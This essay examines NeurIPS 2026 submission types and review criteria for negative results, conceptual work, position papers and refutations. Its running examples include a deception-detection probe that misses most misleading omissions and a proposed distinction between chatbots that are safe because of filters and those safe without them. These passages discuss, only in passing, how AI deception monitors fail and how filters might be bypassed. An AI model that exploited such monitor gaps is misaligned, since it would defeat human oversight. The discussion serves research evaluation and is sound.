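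Originality is the hardest criterion to meet. The result has to contradict a popular belief. NeurIPS gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier can't separate classes with a nonlinear boundary, which would fail even if the paper were rigorous, clear and significant, because readers already know the result or would expect it. The students' finding may surprise a reviewer who has read several papers reporting 95% accuracy, but another may think it obvious that lying on request differs from misleading someone by omission. The students could strengthen their case by citing papers that recommend such probes for monitoring, or by asking researchers to predict the result before they see it.

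In the post that announced the types, NeurIPS (2026) gave two older papers as examples of Negative Results. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score can't in general meet several reasonable standards of fairness at once. Zhang and colleagues showed that the usual explanations of why simpler models perform well on new data don't work for neural networks. Few doctoral students will produce anything comparable to these famous papers. The tests in which sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods are a more realistic example for them to follow, and the results would probably have counted as surprising because so many researchers had put work into the tool.

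### What the surprise requirement excludes

If researchers are evenly divided over whether a detector works, a careful study showing that it fails could settle the question without contradicting any popular belief. It is also useful to know the size of an expected failure. A company may assume that its detector misses some omissions, but it would act differently if it learned that the detector misses 93% of them rather than 20%.

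The order in which results appear matters too. Suppose 20 teams separately test a detector that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of a promising result by luck. The chance that at least one team gets one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The other teams can't call their failures surprising, because nobody believes in the detector yet. Once the lucky team has published and others rely on its result, a failure contradicts a popular belief and could qualify. The requirement therefore does little to prevent mistaken beliefs, though it lets NeurIPS correct them later.

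There is still a reasonable case for the requirement, since most research ideas fail and a conference that already handles more than 20,000 submissions could not review an account of every failure. But NeurIPS could select for importance alone. That would be the better filter for safety methods, because people who deploy a detector need to know about its failures whether or not experts expected them.

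### A new definition of safety

The second invented paper defines two senses in which a chatbot can be safe. A chatbot is "guarded" if it answers few harmful requests with its filters on, and "disinclined" if it answers few with them off. Chatbots A and B both answer 2% of harmful requests with their filters on, but with the filters off, A answers 60% and B answers 3%. A test with the filters on would rate them equally safe, but someone who got past A's filters would have a much more dangerous tool than someone who got past B's. The author argues that the distinction also applies to AI agents and to models that help with laboratory work, but has tested only the two chatbots.

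This narrow test need not disqualify a paper under Concept & Feasibility. NeurIPS allows the scope of an idea to exceed what one paper can validate, and it accepts conceptual arguments as part of the support. The support must still be strong, whereas workshop papers may present ideas that are only partly worked out. A careful paper could meet that standard, but it would have to show why the distinction should hold for agents as well and include experiments that point to its wider importance.

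The paper would more likely fail on originality, where NeurIPS asks for "highly novel ideas". Researchers already know that a filter is different from a model's own tendencies. The paper makes this distinction precise and measurable, which can be very useful, but a reviewer could fairly say that it isn't highly novel.

The examples NeurIPS chose for this type also suggest that it had bold new methods in mind. One is capsule networks, a neural network design that its inventors tried mainly on handwritten digits. The other is stochastic variational inference, a technique for fitting statistical models to large datasets. Both papers present a new method with promising early experiments, and neither is mainly a definition or an argument. The type may therefore help ambitious methods that haven't yet outperformed existing ones more than it helps conceptual safety work.

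NeurIPS would probably recommend its Evaluations & Datasets track for the chatbot paper's definition. Its announcement discusses a very similar case, *Fairness Through Awareness*, a largely theoretical paper from 2011 that defines a kind of fairness and gives an algorithm for it. NeurIPS says the authors could consider General or Theory, but recommends Evaluations & Datasets because the main contribution is a new fairness metric. That track has its own review form, and NeurIPS (2026) publishes separate guidelines for it.

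If the author could prove theorems about guarded and disinclined systems, the paper might have its best chance under Theory. Reviewers there may count a new mathematical definition as significant in itself, and the paper would need no experiments. The same idea is therefore more likely to be accepted in mathematical form than in prose, even if the mathematics adds little to the argument.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, a 2025 paper, reports negative results, but NeurIPS assigns it to Evaluations & Datasets because it is mainly about experimental evaluation. The students face a similar decision about the detector paper, which belongs under Negative Results only if its explanation matters more than its test scores. Experienced authors can probably guess how reviewers will see such a case, but newcomers may guess wrong and can't correct the choice until the next year's conference.

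### Reviewers who ask for a solution

The rule that authors needn't offer a remedy addresses a complaint by Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol who studies how neural networks differ from human minds. Bowers writes in a blog post prompted by an ICML rejection that reviewers of his group's critical papers seldom dispute the findings, but object that the group has exposed a problem without solving it, or that some other model might succeed where the tested ones failed. He thinks this misunderstands falsification, because refuting a published conclusion about certain models should be enough, without refuting every model anyone might build later.

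He quotes several reviews. One ICML reviewer acknowledged the group's extra experiments but kept a negative recommendation because the paper offered no way to overcome the problem. An ICLR reviewer said the paper would have been stronger with a proposed solution. The journal PLOS Computational Biology, which has no annual deadline, asked for a model that would reproduce the human behaviour, so annual deadlines can't be the whole explanation.

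Bowers chose the quotations from one group's rejections, and some can be read differently. The ICML editor wrote that a remedy was "not necessary for acceptance" but that an empirical paper needed a more thorough investigation. NeurIPS now requires much the same depth from Negative Results papers, so that paper might have failed under the new criteria too. Written rules also may not change how reviewers judge papers. A reviewer of the same paper held the missing remedy against it, even though the editor didn't require one. The same gap exists at ICLR between its written rule on state-of-the-art results and what reviewers do.

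Bowers wants conferences to publish a failure only if it really undermines an important claim. When the claim is famous, his test gives nearly the same result as NeurIPS's, because a convincing refutation will surprise the people who believed the claim. If a claim matters but many experts already doubt it, Bowers would publish the refutation, but NeurIPS might not.

### The wider case for negative results

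Karl and colleagues argue more broadly in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) that the field often treats a result as good only if a new method beats the state of the art. This distorts the published record, gives researchers poor incentives and wastes effort. It also widens the gap between research and application, since a small gain in predictive performance may not matter to someone using the method.

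*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes a "chronic allergy to negative results" in machine learning. Authors hold back failures and publishers select against them, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. As with conceptual papers, a count of rejections would miss work that authors never submitted.

The same paper proposes that reviewers judge a study before its results are known. Authors would submit a hypothesis and a plan for the experiments, reviewers would suggest improvements, and the study would be published whatever the result. Results would no longer need to be surprising. The students could have submitted their plan to test the probe on omissions and would have had no reason to put the failure in an appendix. Reviewers could also have asked for the geography test while it was still easy to add.

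But the plan would need its own round of review, and waiting more than four months for a NeurIPS decision before starting work would be impractical. The scheme better suits a journal with rolling review. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* also acknowledges that it wouldn't suit all machine learning research, mainly because there are too few good reviewers. Exploratory work is another difficulty, since researchers often don't know what to test until they have seen some results.

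### Position papers

An author with an argument and no new result can try the position paper track, which NeurIPS first ran in 2025. Of nearly 700 submissions that year, NeurIPS (2025) considered 496 after withdrawals and initial checks and accepted 40, or about 8%, compared with 24.52% in the main track. The organisers kept the number small to give each accepted author more attention and help with presentation. This meant turning down some papers with high scores, so the low rate is poor evidence that reviewers dislike arguments.

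The first year also went badly. NeurIPS (2026) later reported that about 35% of reviewers didn't respond. Decisions came so late that some authors missed the deadlines of other conferences. Authors could answer a survey about their reviews but couldn't discuss them with the reviewers. For 2026 the organisers promised a discussion period, the main track's timetable, reviewers from a shared pool and acceptance rates closer to those of other tracks. They also responded to complaints of a bias against technical topics. The shared pool should help with this, though it may also bring in reviewers with little experience of judging an argument.

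A position paper has to argue for what people should do, and its title must state the position. NeurIPS (2026) accepts reasoning, experiments or a synthesis of earlier work as support. "Chatbots Are Safe in Two Different Senses" would be a poor fit, but "Developers Should Test Chatbots With Their Filters Off" could qualify. The author must explain in up to 250 words why the paper suits this track, and the organisers may reject a paper that clearly belongs in another track. A researcher can't use the track as a fallback for a paper that proposes a definition and seems unlikely to be accepted as Concept & Feasibility.

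Authors must also write the final text substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. To enforce this, NeurIPS (2026) ran the detection software Pangram on the submissions. Pangram divided each paper into passages of about 100 words and calculated the share that it classed as AI-generated. The chairs rejected 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4%). They rejected 77 of these for scoring at least 90%, and the other 101, which had lower scores, on additional grounds, such as a score of 50% or more when the authors hadn't declared any use of AI. They said they would reject another 123 unless their authors documented how they had written them.

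The chairs tried to avoid false accusations. Pangram never flagged proofreading or light copy-editing in their tests, which used only ten samples of text. The chairs placed the burden of proof on authors whose papers were in doubt. Someone who had drafted in one language and translated with AI might have struggled to meet it without saved versions.

When Pangram checked its usual longer passages, 42.7% of position papers scored at least 90%, compared with 9.3% of a sample from Evaluations & Datasets. The chairs think something about the position track is partly responsible for the difference. One plausible reason is that AI can produce a fluent argument in minutes, while a benchmark still takes some work to build and run. If reviewers come to see polished arguments as easy to produce, they will have a new reason to trust papers with measurements over arguments, even arguments written entirely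 by people.

### Checking published claims

Researchers who test someone else's result can also submit to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR 2018 as an invitation to repeat published experiments and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. NeurIPS acknowledges that the field's usual novelty standard doesn't reward such work, and says that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. The track doesn't require results to be surprising, so it could accept some of the failures that Negative Results excludes.

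Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a rolling-review journal, does the main reviewing for the NeurIPS 2026 reproducibility track. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), authors could submit to TMLR at any time, but a paper needed to be accepted there by 30 September to be considered for the 2026 conference. It then went through a light check of whether it suited the track. Authors present these papers only at the Sydney site. The papers don't count as part of the NeurIPS proceedings, which is a disadvantage for students who need the conference's name on their CV.

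The track covers claims published since 2025 in leading conferences and journals, so a paper on the students' own failed probe wouldn't qualify. They could submit a replication that found a detector published in 2025 missed omissions, even if every reviewer had expected that result. An image defence from 2018 would be too old to retest for this track.

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) go further and propose a track for papers that challenge published work, including work whose experiments can be repeated but don't support its conclusions. They argue that conferences can't realistically keep flawed papers out, because reviewers are unpaid and have only weeks, while finding a deep flaw often takes longer. Conferences also have no good way to correct the record afterwards, because they can't compel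 authors to withdraw a paper or attach a correction to it.

One of their examples won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022. It presented a way to train models while keeping people's data private. Carlini and two colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that the proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion. In another case, a researcher found that the inventors of a new training algorithm had tuned the rival method badly. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it. Schaeffer and colleagues note that some of their observations come from anecdotes and personal experience, since there is little peer-reviewed evidence on what happens to critiques.

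In the proposed track, reviewers would check that a critique is rigorous, constructive and addresses central claims. They would also consider how influential the criticised work is. Its authors could respond, and the conference would link the two papers so that readers of the original could find the critique. Without such a link, critiques are easy to miss. An article in the online journal Distill that disputed a well-known paper on adversarial examples has only 2% as many citations as that paper.

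Schaeffer and colleagues answer three objections:

- Conferences already publish important refutations. They reply that reviewers are often indifferent to the work under attack and sometimes have ties to it. One author met such indifference even at TMLR, which invites reproducibility studies.
- The track could attract petty or hostile papers. They would reject critiques that deal only with minor details or attack people, and let the original authors take part in the review.
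- Refutations can be wrong too. A group that disputed the robustness of an image defence later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues accept the risk and suggest strict standards, with several rounds of discussion if necessary.

The first objection has become stronger since the proposal was written, because NeurIPS now has both a Negative Results type and a reproducibility track. Neither provides the proposed link to the original paper or the formal role for its authors. Those two features seem the most valuable parts of the proposal, and a conference could adopt them without creating a track. The reply to the third objection is less convincing, because several rounds of careful discussion would need reviewer time that, by the proposal's own account, conferences don't have.

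One of their cases also shows why people who want more refutations need conceptual papers. In 2020 Carlini complained that he could never write a paper breaking InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data, because its inventors called it private without defining what that meant. The students have the same problem with deception. Until someone defines deception clearly enough to settle whether a misleading omission counts, the maker of a failed detector can reply that the detector was never meant to catch omissions.

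### Figures that would test the new types

NeurIPS has published no submission counts or acceptance rates by contribution type. It announced its decisions on 24 September. The subjects listed in its 8 November newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026) included grants, tutorials and the journal track, but not results by type. In 2025, the program chairs released the main track's totals by the end of September.

Acceptance rates alone would be hard to interpret. If NeurIPS accepted 10% of Negative Results papers and 25% of General ones, reviewers might be biased, they might be applying the high bar as instructed, or authors might have used the new type for failed projects they would otherwise have abandoned. Counts of accepted papers can also make the new type look more successful than it is. If NeurIPS accepted 60 papers under Negative Results but had accepted 55 comparable papers in 2025 without any label,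 nearly all of the 60 would be the kind of paper it already accepted.

For a fair comparison, someone would therefore need to sort the 2025 submissions, including the rejected ones, by the new definitions, and find the negative results and conceptual papers that authors still entered as General in 2026. To see whether the instructions had any effect, NeurIPS could count how often reviewers of Negative Results papers still complained about a missing solution, and how often they gave low marks for originality because they found the result unsurprising. If most rejections came from the second complaint, the organisers would know to change the originality criterion.

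An experiment could separate the effect of the label from the quality of the papers. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two committees. It could repeat this with negative results whose authors agreed to take part, giving one committee the General criteria and the other the Negative Results criteria. If the committee using the Negative Results criteria accepted fewer of them, the high bar would be hurting authors more than the protection helped them.

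These 2026 figures can't show whether the types changed what researchers chose to study, because authors had mostly finished their experiments when they selected a type in May. The 2027 round will be the first in which a team could have planned a negative result or a conceptual paper with these criteria in mind.
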